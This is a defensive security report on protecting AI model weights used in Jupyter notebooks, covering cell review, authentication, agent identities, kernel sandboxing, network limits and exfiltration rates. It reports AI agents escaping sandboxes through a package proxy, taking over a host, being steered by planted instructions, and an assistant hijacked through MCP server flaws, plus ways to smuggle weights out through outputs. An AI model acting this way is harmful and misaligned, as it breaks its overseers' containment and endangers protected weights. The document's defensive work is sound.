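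With the file setting alone, a notebook would still work. If the Python software in the kernel used Linux's check, it would refuse to import libraries or run startup scripts that failed it. This could stop Lena's kernel from running code that a colleague planted in a shared folder, unless the colleague could also mark the file as approved. But the check wouldn't cover cells, because they aren't files. Lena could open a refused script as text, paste it into a cell and run it.

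The interactive setting is more drastic. A version of Python adapted to follow it would refuse to open its own command prompt, but a Jupyter kernel doesn't use that prompt. The kernel is a Python program that receives text in messages and passes it to Python to run, so Python treats it as an ordinary script. For the setting to affect notebooks, Jupyter's developers would have to make the kernel check it too. The kernel would then have to reject every cell, so Lena could read and edit her notebook but not run it.

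Interpreters have to cooperate because Linux can't distinguish code from the other data a program reads. To Linux, a message to a notebook kernel is just bytes arriving on a connection, which could be a number or a command. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page gives Python on a server as an example of an interpreter that developers should adapt, since its scripts can use any system function and open arbitrary files. One interpreter that ignores the settings would be enough to get around them, and a research machine usually has several.

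Even if an interpreter cooperates by checking a script, someone could change the script between the check and the moment the interpreter reads it. Linux prevents anyone from opening a script for writing while it runs directly, but it doesn't protect a script that an interpreter opens itself. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a proposed addition to Linux, would let interpreters block such changes.

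These settings suit a machine that runs only finished, approved scripts, where they would stop an intruder from using the installed Python to run new code. They could help enforce the draft standard's ban inside an enclave, but they can't make an interactive notebook safe.

### Signing cells

An organisation could extend binary authorization to cells by having the kernel run only those that carry a reviewer's signature. Jupyter's message and trust signatures don't do this, since neither shows that a second person approved the code. The reviewer would have to be someone other than the cell's author, because if Lena signed her own cells, an intruder with her account could probably sign cells too.

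The larger difficulty is that a cell's effect depends on what ran before it. Suppose Omar signs a cell that saves the variable "result" to a shared folder. The cell is harmless if "result" holds an average, but it copies part of the weights if an earlier cell has put a layer of the model in "result". This is the kind of composition attack that Thiergart and colleagues describe, carried out with cells. To prevent it, reviewers would have to approve a whole sequence of cells that starts in a fresh kernel, and then Lena could no longer choose her next cell after seeing the last result.

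Reviewing cells would also take a lot of labour. If Lena runs 50 cells in a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes more than eight hours, so every researcher would need a full-time reviewer. A language model could read cells much faster, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to mislead such reviewers. An attacker who controls a notebook could keep rewriting a cell until the model accepted it.

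### Reviewing a notebook before a scheduled run

Reviewing a finished notebook once and running it as a job is more practical. Lena develops her analysis in a notebook on a small model, with no access to the protected weights. When it works, she turns the notebook into a script and submits it to the repository. Omar approves it, the build system signs it, and the job runs on the large model without anyone typing into it. Lena then reads the results. This works like the training job, so Google's system covers it fully. It also fits the draft standard, which allows free experimentation outside the enclave and signed code inside.

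The conversion matters because if the job started a notebook server and sent it the approved cells, anyone who could reach the kernel might add others. Omar should also review the settings Lena can change between runs, such as the layer to measure and the output folder, as Google requires for its own jobs. Otherwise she could get approval for a script that saves one small measurement and then point it at the whole model.

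This arrangement takes away much of what makes notebooks useful. A researcher who noticed something odd in a layer's numbers couldn't investigate it in the next cell, but would have to wait for a reviewer, a build and perhaps a place in the scheduler's queue. Researchers could compensate by collecting more measurements in each run, but only for questions they can foresee. Some behaviour may appear only in the large model, so working with the small one wouldn't help them prepare for it. The arrangement suits repeated analyses and large experiments better than exploration.

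### A restricted library instead of raw access

The remaining option is to leave the cells unreviewed but keep the weights out of their reach. Lena's notebook calls a small set of functions, which run in a separate program that holds the model. Only that program has to pass review and attestation before it receives the key. Lena can still choose each step after seeing the previous result.

The approved program has to run under a different account from Lena's kernel, and preferably on another machine, as in the services that host a model for researchers. If the library loads the weights into her kernel, any cell can bypass its functions and read the weights directly from memory, however carefully someone wrote and signed the library.

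RAND's first alternative at the third level is a design of this kind. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that runs the model's layers on an input and returns the final layer's result, and another that works backwards to calculate how the input should change. Neither returns the weights. But RAND also shows how easily a reasonable function can leak them. A function that reads one weight by its position looks trivial, but a researcher can extract all the weights by calling it billions of times. An engineer can also extract them through a function that accepts any formula for scoring the model and returns the score.

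Interpretability research makes it harder to choose which functions to allow, because researchers want to read and change the model's internals, and each function added at their request could create a leak. The security team would have to consider combinations of functions as well as single ones. Even so, reviewing a library that changes occasionally is a much smaller job than reviewing every cell researchers type. RAND would open the fine-tuning functions only to trusted researchers, so the program holding the weights must identify the person behind each call. If a team runs its kernels under one shared account, the account name won't identify that person.

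## How can a notebook server know who is asking, and what they may do?

A program that guards model weights can refuse a request from the wrong person only if it can identify who sent it. By default, Jupyter Server checks that a client has a secret, which doesn't identify the sender, and then lets every client that passes do everything. An organisation can replace both steps with stronger ones, but most rules it could set become ineffective once a person or an AI agent is allowed to run code.

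### The token and the cookie

When a Jupyter Server starts, it generates a random token. The example in Jupyter's documentation has 48 hexadecimal digits, which allows 2¹⁹² possibilities, so nobody will guess it. A program usually sends the token in a request header, and a person can type it into the login form or open a web address that contains it.

Finding a token is much easier than guessing one. The server prints an address containing the token in the terminal for the user to copy into a browser. The command "jupyter server list" prints such an address for every server the user is running. In *Jupysec*, a conference talk, Lucas (2023) of NVIDIA's AI Red Team started JupyterLab in a container and obtained its token by running this command inside. On a cluster, the scheduler usually saves a job's terminal output to a file, so the token may end up in a folder that colleagues can read. Addresses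 also stay in browser histories and appear in screenshots.

After the first login, the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. The user doesn't need the token again until they switch browsers, clear their cookies or start a server on a new port. The server signs its cookies with a secret that it keeps in a file. Up to version 2.17.0, that secret stayed the same when the user changed their password. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-69* (2026), a stolen cookie therefore kept working after a password change and a restart. A user who changed the password after a break-in could wrongly believe that the intruder was locked out. Version 2.18.0 fixed the flaw.

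A user can set a password instead of using the random token, and Jupyter stores it as a hash in a settings file. Setting a password turns the token off by default. The password doesn't appear in the terminal or the server list, but people choose weaker secrets than a random generator does and keep them longer. Setting both the token and the password to empty strings removes the login.

Neither secret identifies a person. If Lena gives Omar her token, the server can't distinguish his requests from hers.

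### Identity provider and authorizer

Version 2.0 of Jupyter Server split the decision about each request into two steps, and administrators can replace the code for either. The identity provider works out who is making the request and returns a user record, or nothing if it doesn't recognise the client. The authorizer then receives that record and answers yes or no:

allowed = is_authorized(user, action, resource)

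If the answer is no, the server returns the error "403 Forbidden".

The default identity provider accepts the token or password, then generates random user details, such as a display name, and stores them in a browser cookie. A client that doesn't send the cookie back looks like a new anonymous user on every request. The details help collaborators tell cursors apart, but they don't prove who someone is, and Jupyter's changelog lists a feature that lets users edit their own identity values. To get real names, an organisation has to supply an identity provider that checks with the organisation's login service, or use JupyterHub, where people log in individually.

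The default authorizer always answers yes. An administrator who writes a stricter one can combine three actions with the parts of the server they apply to:

| Part of the server | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Open them | Create, change or delete them | |
| Kernels | List them and see their status | Start, stop or restart them | Send code and receive output |
| Terminals | List them | Start or stop them | Type commands |
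| Notebook conversion | Produce a web page or other format, which may run code on some configurations | | |
| The server itself | See its status | Shut it down | |

The "execute" permission still matters more than the others, as Jupyter's documentation warns, because the authorizer checks only requests to the server, and code in a kernel can open or change files without sending a request.

### A read-only colleague

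Suppose Lena wants Omar to follow her experiment without being able to change or run anything. With one shared token, no rule could treat them differently, so they use JupyterHub. *Granting read-only access to user servers*, an example in JupyterHub's code repository, shows how to set this up. The administrator defines a read-only permission in the hub and grants it to Omar. Lena's server runs an authorizer with a simple rule:

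allowed, if user = Lena or action = read

Omar logs in under his own name and opens Lena's server. He can browse her files, but the server rejects his attempts to save changes or run cells.

Omar's read-only access depends on Lena's server having the special authorizer, because the hub checks only whether he may reach her server. Without that authorizer, the server uses the default one, and Omar can run any code as Lena even though the hub's settings still list him as read-only. Cylc, a tool for scheduling scientific computations that runs on Jupyter Server, avoids this by installing its own authorizer when an administrator starts the hub with Cylc's command. That authorizer refuses every request from another user except requests to Cylc that the owner has allowed.

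Even with the authorizer in place, Omar may see too much. His requests go through a server running under Lena's account, so the operating system checks her permissions, not his. Cylc's *Authorizing Others to Access Your Workflows* advises against read-only access to JupyterLab for this reason. If Lena's folder contains a dataset that Omar isn't cleared for, he can open it, and if it contains a script with a saved login, he can use that login to do more than read. Lena can confine the server to one folder, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-68* (2026) describes a flaw, in versions up to 2.17.0, that let a logged-in user reach neighbouring folders whose names began the same way, such as "probes-private" when the server was confined to "probes".

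Omar also gets less access than Lena probably intended. He can see only what she has saved, not results as they appear, because a kernel's output reaches the browser over the same WebSocket that carries code to the kernel, and the server requires "execute" permission for the whole connection. In *Trying to Setup Read-Only Access for the Shared-Servers*, a thread on the project's forum, a JupyterHub administrator asked for a way to share a server read-only and was told that this wasn't yet possible without support in Jupyter Server and JupyterLab. The authorizer can refuse a visitor's requests, but JupyterLab has no proper viewing mode.

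Letting Omar edit files but not run them is riskier than it sounds, although Jupyter's developers give such a configuration as an example. He could change a cell that Lena runs the next morning, and his code would run with her permissions. Before version 2.20.0, the flaw in notebook conversion might have let him do this without waiting for her to run the cell.

Lena would do better to copy finished notebooks into a project folder that Omar can read from his own account. The operating system then checks his permissions, and he needs no access to her server. No arrangement prevents her from giving him her password, as Cylc's developers concede.

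### Stronger logins

Many institutions already put a better login in front of their notebooks. *SubMIT* (2025) reports that a physics computing facility at MIT requires two-factor authentication for all users, whether they connect through SSH or JupyterHub. *Delivering Science as a Service* (2026) reports that researchers at NERSC reach Jupyter through a web login that accepts accounts from their home institutions.

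With single sign-on, the organisation's login service checks who the user is, so the notebook server never handles a password. When someone leaves, closing one account ends their access everywhere. A hardware key, a small device that signs a challenge from the login service, makes the login much harder to attack. The signature is valid only for the genuine site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing it can reuse. But the browser still receives a cookie after login, and a thief who copies that cookie can get in without the key.

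An authenticating proxy stops unauthenticated users before they reach the notebook server, as MIT's supercomputing portal does. A proxy in front of a vulnerable Marimo server would have rejected the request to its unprotected terminal. The proxy protects the server only if nobody can bypass it. Another user on the same compute node often can, so the notebook server should also keep its own token.

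Short-lived credentials bound to a device protect against a stolen cookie. Lena's laptop holds a private key in a security chip that doesn't release it, and the server accepts her session only with fresh signatures from that key, so a copy of her cookie is useless on another computer. Cloud keys stored on notebook servers can also be bound to a machine. The AI agent that broke in through Marimo in May 2026 used its stolen keys from outside the server, which would have failed if the keys had worked only from that machine. It could still have used them from the server itself, where defenders had a better chance of noticing.

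Approval by a second person protects against the theft of one account. Lena asks to open a session with the large model, and Omar approves the request with his own hardware key. A thief with Lena's login can't open the session alone, and if Lena herself is dishonest, she has to give Omar a plausible reason. But Omar approves only the opening of the session, not the cells Lena runs in it. The approval should name the model and the purpose, and expire after a few hours, since a kernel can otherwise run for days. If Omar receives ten requests a day, he will probably stop reading them.

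The remaining step is to ask for the hardware key again before mounting the weights (making their storage visible to the kernel as a folder). Lena can write code, read papers and plot old results in a session with no access to the weights. When she needs them, the system sends a prompt to her registered phone or key and, once she approves, attaches the folder for a limited time. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard procedure for such prompts, called CIBA, in which the request goes directly to the login service and the user approves it on a separate device. This protects a session that Lena left open, and most of her sessions will have no weights to steal. The system should mount the weights only in a fresh kernel, because an intruder may have planted code in the old one that could read them.

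None of these measures stops an attacker who controls Lena's laptop. Malware can wait until she has logged in, touched her key and obtained Omar's approval, then send cells through her open session. The device check passes because it is her device. The measures also don't stop Lena from stealing the weights if she has permission to use them. In both cases the system has correctly identified Lena, and only limits on the kernel and a record of its activity can still help.

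### AI agents as clients

Programs can use a notebook server as easily as people can, since the token also works in a request header. More and more of these programs are AI agents. The Jupyter MCP server, maintained by Datalayer, lets an AI assistant read and edit notebooks and run their cells. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for assistants to use outside tools.

In its standalone form, this MCP server sits between the assistant and Jupyter Server. The assistant presents one secret to the MCP server, which presents another to Jupyter. According to Datalayer's security guide, the first secret has been required since version 1.0.0 unless the user starts the MCP server with the option "--insecure-mcp-noauth". Datalayer warns that any client can then run arbitrary code in the connected kernel. Jupyter Server still requires its token, but the MCP server supplies a valid one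 for every client, so the protection the owner sees in Jupyter's settings no longer keeps those clients out.

Users who kept the login on were exposed for a different reason. Pluto Security, a company that sells security software for AI tools, found that the MCP server checked the secret on its main route but not on two management routes added later. Anyone who could reach the MCP server could disconnect it from the user's notebook and point it at a different Jupyter server. This flaw, CVE-2026-77318, has a severity score of 7.3. A second flaw on the same routes, rated 9.3, let a malicious website send these requests through the browser of anyone who visited it while the MCP server was running. Pluto Security reported both flaws on July 6, 2026, and Datalayer released a fix in version 1.0.3 five days later.

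Pluto Security demonstrated two attacks using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant. In one, the assistant read a confidential customer list and, after the switch, saved its summary into the attacker's notebook. In the other, the attacker briefly swapped in a copy of the notebook with one figure changed, and the assistant read the false figure and later wrote it into the real notebook. The assistant didn't notice either switch, and it received no notice that the server had changed. Pluto Security's claim that a website could hijack a company's "entire internal data" goes beyond what it demonstrated. The attacker received what the assistant wrote after the switch but had no direct access to the original server.

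Developers keep making this mistake. Marimo's terminal lacked a check that its other connections had, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1478* (2026) describes unprotected routes in jupyter-lsp, a JupyterLab add-on, that exposed files outside Jupyter's folder. Jiang and colleagues describe another case in nbgitpuller, a tool that copies shared files into users' notebook servers. Its developers fixed the problem by requiring a login on every route. Jupyter Server now has an option to require a login on all routes by default. Turning it on is an easy precaution for a server with many add-ons, but it wouldn't cover a separate program such as the standalone MCP server.

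Agents also work poorly with stronger logins. Datalayer's program doesn't yet support single sign-on, so an organisation that requires a hardware key would have to issue the agent a token that bypasses the key. If the program logs in with a password, it logs in again automatically when the session expires, so a short session doesn't limit an agent as it does a person who has walked away. JupyterHub can issue tokens with narrow permissions, but according to its documentation the default setting, "inherit", gives a token all its owner's permissions.

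### Should an agent have its own identity?

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent Lena's token. It can then work in her kernel with the model she has loaded, and everything it does appears under her name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and argues that it leaves nobody accountable, because other services can't distinguish the agent from the user. If the agent misbehaves, the only remedy is to cancel Lena's own access.

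The alternative is an on-behalf-of token. The agent sends the login service its own credential together with Lena's token, and receives a new token that names both of them in separate fields. A service can then identify the agent as acting for Lena, and can refuse the agent while still admitting her. Datalayer's *Identity* describes support for this in the Jupyter MCP server. Each request can carry a username, the name of the client program, and a list of scopes, such as permission to run code or edit notebooks. A credential with no scopes has full access, because Datalayer treats it as the user acting in person. An administrator who forgets to fill in the list would therefore give the agent Lena's full authority.

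A program that serves several people can also mix up their identities. Datalayer tested a version of the connection that remembers its session. When one user opened it and another sent a request over it, the tool ran as the first user without any error. Datalayer avoids that kind of connection and advises running a separate process for each user, because a shared process may have stored someone's credentials in places its developers haven't thought of.

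Named tokens do more to improve the record of who did what than to limit the agent. If the agent's token allows it to run code but not to read data, it can still read the data by running a cell in Lena's kernel. To limit what the agent can do, it needs a separate account and a separate kernel. It then loses access to Lena's variables and her loaded model, so it has to load its own copy of the model or call functions in a program that holds the weights.

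That loss is worth accepting for work near valuable weights, because text in a file can steer an agent, as Sysdig's planted instruction did with the AI-driven attackers. An agent doing legitimate work for Lena could just as easily follow an instruction hidden in a dataset. An intermediary can at least keep passwords and keys from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes MiniScope, which makes requests for the agent without showing it any reusable credential. The agent can't print a key it has never seen, but it can still misuse its access during the session.

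The standards for this are unsettled. The NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre within NIST, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should last for one task or permanently, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. It has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more.

### Checking the settings with jupysec

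A server may not be using the good settings its administrator chose, because settings can come from about a dozen configuration files and from the command that starts the server. NVIDIA's AI Red Team wrote jupysec, a free tool that looks for dangerous settings. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes almost 100 jupysec rules, based on weaknesses the team had found or used in its own test attacks.

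According to PyPI's *Jupyter Security Utilities*, the page from which users install the tool, the rules test whether:

- running servers require a token;
- browser and server communicate over an encrypted connection;
- a server accepts connections from other machines;
- programs are present in the folders that IPython runs at startup;
- the configuration contains unusual lines with known malicious uses;
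- anyone has sent a kernel "silent" commands, which the kernel runs without showing them to other attached windows.

The user can run the rules as a script or from a button in JupyterLab. Each finding gives the file and line, the reason for the risk and a suggested repair. jupysec doesn't make the repair itself, since that would probably break something the user relies on, and some findings are false alarms. For example, it can't tell whether a startup script connects a researcher to remote storage or copies data to an attacker.

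jupysec is useful for catching a missing token or an exposed port before an attacker does. It is much weaker after a break-in, because it runs under the user's account and an intruder with that account could alter the tool or its report. It also keeps no history, so anyone who wants to know what changed since last week has to save the reports. PyPI's list of tests doesn't mention authorizers, so a clean report wouldn't show whether Omar's read-only access is really read-only. Lena can check that by asking him to run a cell.

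## How far can a kernel be confined?

Someone who controls a researcher's laptop can send code to her kernel after she has passed every login check. An organisation should therefore assume that code in a kernel may be hostile, whether it comes from an intruder, a malicious notebook, an AI agent or the researcher herself. The organisation can do a lot to stop such code from taking over the machine or connecting to other systems. But it can't seal the kernel completely, because the researcher has to see results, and any channel that carries results can also carry model weights. A strict limit on the volume of results can make stealing a very large model's weights slow.

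### Five boundaries around a kernel

The simplest measure is to run Lena's kernel under a separate account that can open the project folder but none of her other files. Hostile code in a cell can't read her SSH keys or her other projects. This barely slows the kernel, which can use the graphics processors (GPUs) as usual. But all the accounts on a machine share the same copy of Linux, so a flaw in Linux can give the code control of the whole machine.

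A container goes further by giving the kernel its own view of files, processes and the network, but programs inside it still send their requests to the host's copy of Linux. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the guide to a service that isolates containers on its Kubernetes clusters, warns that a flaw in Linux or in the container software could let code escape. A careless configuration can let code escape without such a flaw, as with the notebook container whose access to the Docker socket let an AI agent take over the host.

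gVisor puts another program between the container and Linux. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does most of the work Linux would do. When code in the container asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request itself. It needs to make only a limited set of requests to the host, and a filter blocks the rest, so an attacker who breaks into gVisor still can't exploit most flaws in the host's Linux. According to Google Cloud, a gVisor sandbox starts in under 200 milliseconds and needs little memory. Programs that make very many small requests, such as reading thousands of tiny files, suit it less well.

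GPUs weaken this protection. Programs use a GPU through its driver, which runs with the host's full privileges. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, gVisor copies each request and passes it to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so GPU work runs at nearly full speed. If a driver function that gVisor passes through has a flaw, code in the sandbox can exploit it. gVisor blocks the driver functions it doesn't support, and still protects the host against flaws elsewhere in Linux. Its GPU support works only with certain GPU models and driver versions.

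Google Cloud's gVisor sandboxes don't support some GPU features, such as RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly and is common where a model is spread over several machines. Google Cloud also advises against letting sandboxed containers take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other.

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) says the company's OpenShell sandbox can turn on GPU access without relaxing any limits on files, network connections or system calls. This is the vendor's own claim. Even if it is true, the GPU driver could still be open to attack, because those limits don't fix flaws in it.

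A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own copy of Linux on virtual hardware, so hostile code that gains root there controls only that copy. In Google Cloud's service, each microVM takes one to two seconds to start and uses 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core, which is little for a kernel that runs all day. But Google Cloud's microVMs can't use GPUs. Kata Containers, the open-source software behind them, does support GPUs in another configuration. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes this configuration, which gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The GPU driver then normally runs inside the virtual machine, so a flaw in the driver no longer exposes the host directly, but nobody else can use that GPU while the virtual machine has it.

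The strongest separation is a dedicated host, a physical machine that runs only Lena's work. Her kernel gets the full speed of the GPUs, and there is no other user's work on the machine for it to attack. The drawback is that an expensive machine sits idle while she studies a chart. MIT's rule against putting two users' jobs on one compute node provides this separation only temporarily, since the next user gets the same machine. If valuable weights were nearby, staff would need to restore the machine to a known state between users, in case someone had tampered with it.

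| Layer | What holds the code in | Main cost | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Linux permissions | Almost none | Full access, with the host's driver exposed |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network, on a shared copy of Linux | Very little | Full access, with the host's driver exposed |
| gVisor | A program that handles most requests to Linux | Slower for many small requests | Selected models, with part of the host's driver exposed |
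| MicroVM | A separate copy of Linux on virtual hardware | 1 to 2 seconds to start, some memory | None in Google Cloud's service; whole GPUs with Kata passthrough |
| Dedicated host | Separate hardware | A whole machine | Full access |

An organisation can combine these layers, for example by running a gVisor container under a restricted account on a dedicated host. Even combined, they don't protect anything inside the boundary, such as weights the kernel has already loaded. Google Cloud warns that databases and other services the sandbox can reach need their own protection. A flaw in one such service, the software that attaches storage to a container, could compromise the whole machine.

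Limits inside the boundary do little if the user has root there. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) reports that, according to the security company Tenable, 90.5% of organisations that had set up SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, had root access on in at least one notebook machine. Root access is on by default. The figure doesn't show how many machines had it on. Hostile code on a machine with root access could switch off any firewall or logging program running there.

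### Limits inside the language

Another approach is to restrict Python itself by removing the functions that open files or start other programs. Grist-Core, an open-source spreadsheet, tried something similar. Its users write formulas in Python, and a spreadsheet from a stranger can contain hostile formulas, so Grist runs them in a sandbox. One of the available sandboxes used Pyodide, a version of Python built to run inside a web browser.

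Grist's server ran Pyodide under Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside browsers with the full rights of the account it runs under. To confine formulas, Grist relied on a blocklist, a list of things they may not use. In *Cellbreak*, an account of work at the security company Cyera, Tokarev (2026) reports three ways around it. One followed the links between Python's objects from a harmless object to functions that the blocklist was meant to hide. Another used a module for calling compiled code, which Grist had left in. Someone who got a user to open a malicious document could therefore run any program on the server.

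The flaw is CVE-2026-24002, rated 9.1. According to the description in Tenable's *CVE-2026-24002*, Pyodide on Node "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". Grist fixed it in version 1.7.9, released in January 2026, by running Pyodide under Deno instead. Deno also runs JavaScript, but it blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it. A formula that escapes from Pyodide is now limited to what Deno's permissions allow, whereas the old blocklist had to anticipate every route to something forbidden. An operator can still bypass Deno with one setting, which The Hacker News (2026) warns against using where people may run untrusted formulas.

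Installations that ran formulas in gVisor were not affected. Tokarev warns that such an escape could compromise a hosted service and the data of many customers. He notes that Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, but his warning applies to anyone else who hosts Grist with the weaker sandbox. The Hacker News mentions a similar Pyodide flaw, rated 9.9, in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks.

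A notebook would be harder to restrict than a spreadsheet formula. PyTorch spends most of its time in compiled code, so a kernel without access to compiled code would be useless for AI research. Researchers also routinely inspect and replace Python objects to study a model. Limits on the language may prevent accidents in a notebook, but the barrier against hostile code has to be outside the Python process.

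### ChaosDB

In 2021, Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure Cosmos DB, came with a built-in Jupyter notebook in a container that Microsoft ran. *ChaosDB explained*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik started from a notebook on their own account that year and obtained keys to other customers' databases.

Microsoft had meant all notebook code to run under an unprivileged account. Python code did, but the process that ran C# code had root by mistake, so C# cells also ran as root. Microsoft had also set firewall rules inside the container to keep notebooks away from certain internal addresses, and the researchers used their root access to delete them.

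One of the addresses belonged to the cloud's metadata service, from which the researchers learned that their container was on a shared Microsoft machine. Another belonged to an internal service that supplies machines with settings and certificates, and from it they obtained 25 certificates with their private keys. They could use one certificate to log in to the system that managed the region's containers, which listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers'. The list contained encrypted passwords and keys, which they could decrypt with another of the certificates.

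The researchers could now get the primary key of any database on that cluster, which would let them read, change and delete everything in it. They could also log in to other customers' notebook servers and run code there, or open those customers' saved notebooks. They no longer needed the original notebook, since more than 100 management systems in several regions were reachable from the internet and accepted the same certificate.

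Wiz reported the flaw on August 12. According to Wiz, Microsoft had turned the notebook feature off for every customer by August 14. On August 16, Wiz found that some of the credentials it had obtained no longer worked. Microsoft paid the researchers $40,000. In its *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021), Microsoft advised customers to regenerate their primary keys. It said that its logs showed no unauthorised access apart from the researchers' own, and that nobody, including the researchers, had accessed customer data. Wiz describes "complete unrestricted access" to the databases of several thousand customers. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers collected keys without opening the databases.

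Microsoft notified customers who were actively using notebooks or had created an account between August 7 and 13, but others might have been exposed earlier without knowing it. According to Ohfeld and Tzadik in *ChaosDB*, the service automatically turned notebooks off if a customer didn't use them in the first three days. During those days, an attacker could have taken the key of a customer who had never opened a notebook, and the key would have kept working after notebooks were turned off.

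A stronger sandbox might not have prevented this, since the researchers got out through network connections that the host allowed, not through a flaw in Linux or the container software. Wiz recommends enforcing the firewall rules outside the container, where root inside it can't change them. Separate credentials would also have helped, because a machine that runs customers' notebooks didn't need keys to every customer's databases.

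Cosmos DB later failed in a similar way through a query language. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a flaw that Wiz reported in November 2025 and disclosed in July 2026. Cosmos DB translated customers' queries in Gremlin, a language for searching networks of linked data, into program code and restricted what that code could do. The restrictions had gaps, as Grist's did, and the researchers ran their own commands on a machine that handled many customers' queries. There they obtained a key that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours, finished a redesign in July 2026, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

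CosmosEscape did not involve a notebook, but in both cases Microsoft ran customers' code next to credentials for other customers. Wiz concludes that a shared service needs at least one strong boundary around code that customers control, and that as little as possible should be inside it.

### A 2026 flaw in Google's notebooks

The closest recent case in a cloud notebook product involves Vertex AI Workbench, Google's hosted notebook service. Workbench can run a notebook machine under one person's identity, and it puts that person's credentials in the machine's metadata service. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) reports that an attacker could create such a machine in the name of a victim at any other company. If the victim then opened the notebook, Google's built-in startup script could leak the victim's access token to the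 attacker.

Tenable reported the flaw in November 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026) reproduces the official record, which lists the service as vulnerable from July 21, 2025 to January 30, 2026 and says users don't need to do anything. The attacker owned the notebook and the victim brought the credentials to it, whereas in ChaosDB the attacker would have started from a notebook and moved outwards. A token that worked only for one project would have been much less useful to the attacker than one that carried the victim's full Google Cloud identity.

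### Closing the network

For a kernel near valuable weights, the safest network rule is to block every outbound connection except those to a short list of destinations. The rule has to run on the host or in the network, where code in the kernel can't change it.

The blocked addresses should include the cloud's metadata service, because it can provide credentials as well as information about the machine. In Google Cloud's service, containers under gVisor can't reach the underlying machine's metadata, but containers in microVMs can unless an administrator adds a network rule. An administrator who switched to microVMs for their stronger isolation could lose this protection without noticing.

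A kernel usually needs some credentials, for instance to read a dataset. That credential should expire within hours and give access only to that dataset, because most intruders on notebook servers were after cloud keys. Default permissions are often much broader. According to AWSInsider, Tenable found that 77% of organisations had an overprivileged default account configured in Vertex AI.

Permission to write needs even more care. If the permitted list includes a cloud provider's entire storage service, a thief can copy the weights into their own account with that provider, so the rule should name the organisation's own storage. A kernel with no network access could also get data out through a shared folder, by saving a file in Lena's home directory for a program on a login node to send.

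Installing software is the hardest thing to give up, because researchers constantly need new libraries. The usual solution is a package proxy inside the network, which downloads packages from the internet when a kernel requests them. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes how this failed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment without internet access, but they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package proxy, which was connected to the internet.

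GitLab recommends letting the proxy connect only to the package sites it serves, blocking management functions that ordinary downloads never use, and watching for unusual traffic. An organisation can go further by using a mirror, a store of packages that staff have copied in advance. The mirror has no internet connection, so taking it over doesn't give an attacker a route to the internet. Lena might then wait a day for a new library, which is tolerable if the mirror already holds the common ones.

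The program that enforces the list can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR, an AI security startup, found a way to send data past the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running code in isolation.

### The browser as a way out

Even if the kernel can't open any connections, it still sends Lena's browser whatever she asks to see. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) lists text, tables, error messages and charts among the outputs, all of which can carry model weights. A printed layer is a table of numbers, and an image can store three bytes in each pixel, so a square image 1,000 pixels wide holds about 3 MB. Copying 1 TB this way would take about 333,000 images. Lena would notice if they appeared on her screen, but malware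 on her laptop could collect the kernel's messages without displaying the images.

Disabling the download button doesn't stop users from copying data out of the server, because a cell can print any file that the kernel can read, and a terminal can print files too.

The browser also has its own network connection, normally with access to the whole internet. An output can contain web content that makes the browser send data to another site. Jupyter's trust system doesn't prevent this, because hostile code in Lena's kernel produces its outputs as Lena. The notebook server can tell the browser which sites the page may contact, and near valuable weights that list should contain only the organisation's own sites. The laptop can also apply such a limit itself, which is safer if an intruder might control the server.

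Data can carry a script even when nobody has tampered with the kernel. *CVE-2026-2472* (CVE Reports, 2026), a third-party summary of a flaw in Google's Vertex AI software for Python, describes how versions 1.98.0 to 1.130.0 inserted evaluation data into web reports without making it safe. A script hidden in a dataset could run in the browser of anyone who viewed the report in Jupyter or Colab and steal their credentials.

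Saved outputs can also leak secrets by accident. Suppose Lena prints her settings while debugging, and the output includes a storage key. She saves the notebook with its output and commits it to the team's code repository. Even if she later clears the output and saves again, the repository still holds the old version with the key. Rules that keep research data out of the repository may miss the notebook because it looks like code.

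An organisation can have a program remove all outputs whenever a notebook leaves the protected network. This would have removed Lena's key, but Omar would have received her analysis without the charts. Removing outputs also won't stop a deliberate thief, because a hostile cell that can edit the notebook file could hide data in the notebook's text or code.

### How long a theft would take

The remaining defence is to make the way out narrow. Consider a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its size S is 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. At a steady rate r, copying it takes

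T = S / r

Copying out a terabyte of model weights at 1 MB per second takes about 11.6 days. At 10 kB per second, it takes about 3.2 years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. Anthropic's controls for its more capable models include a limit on the outgoing rate. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls this limit preliminary and explains that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage once the rate is low.

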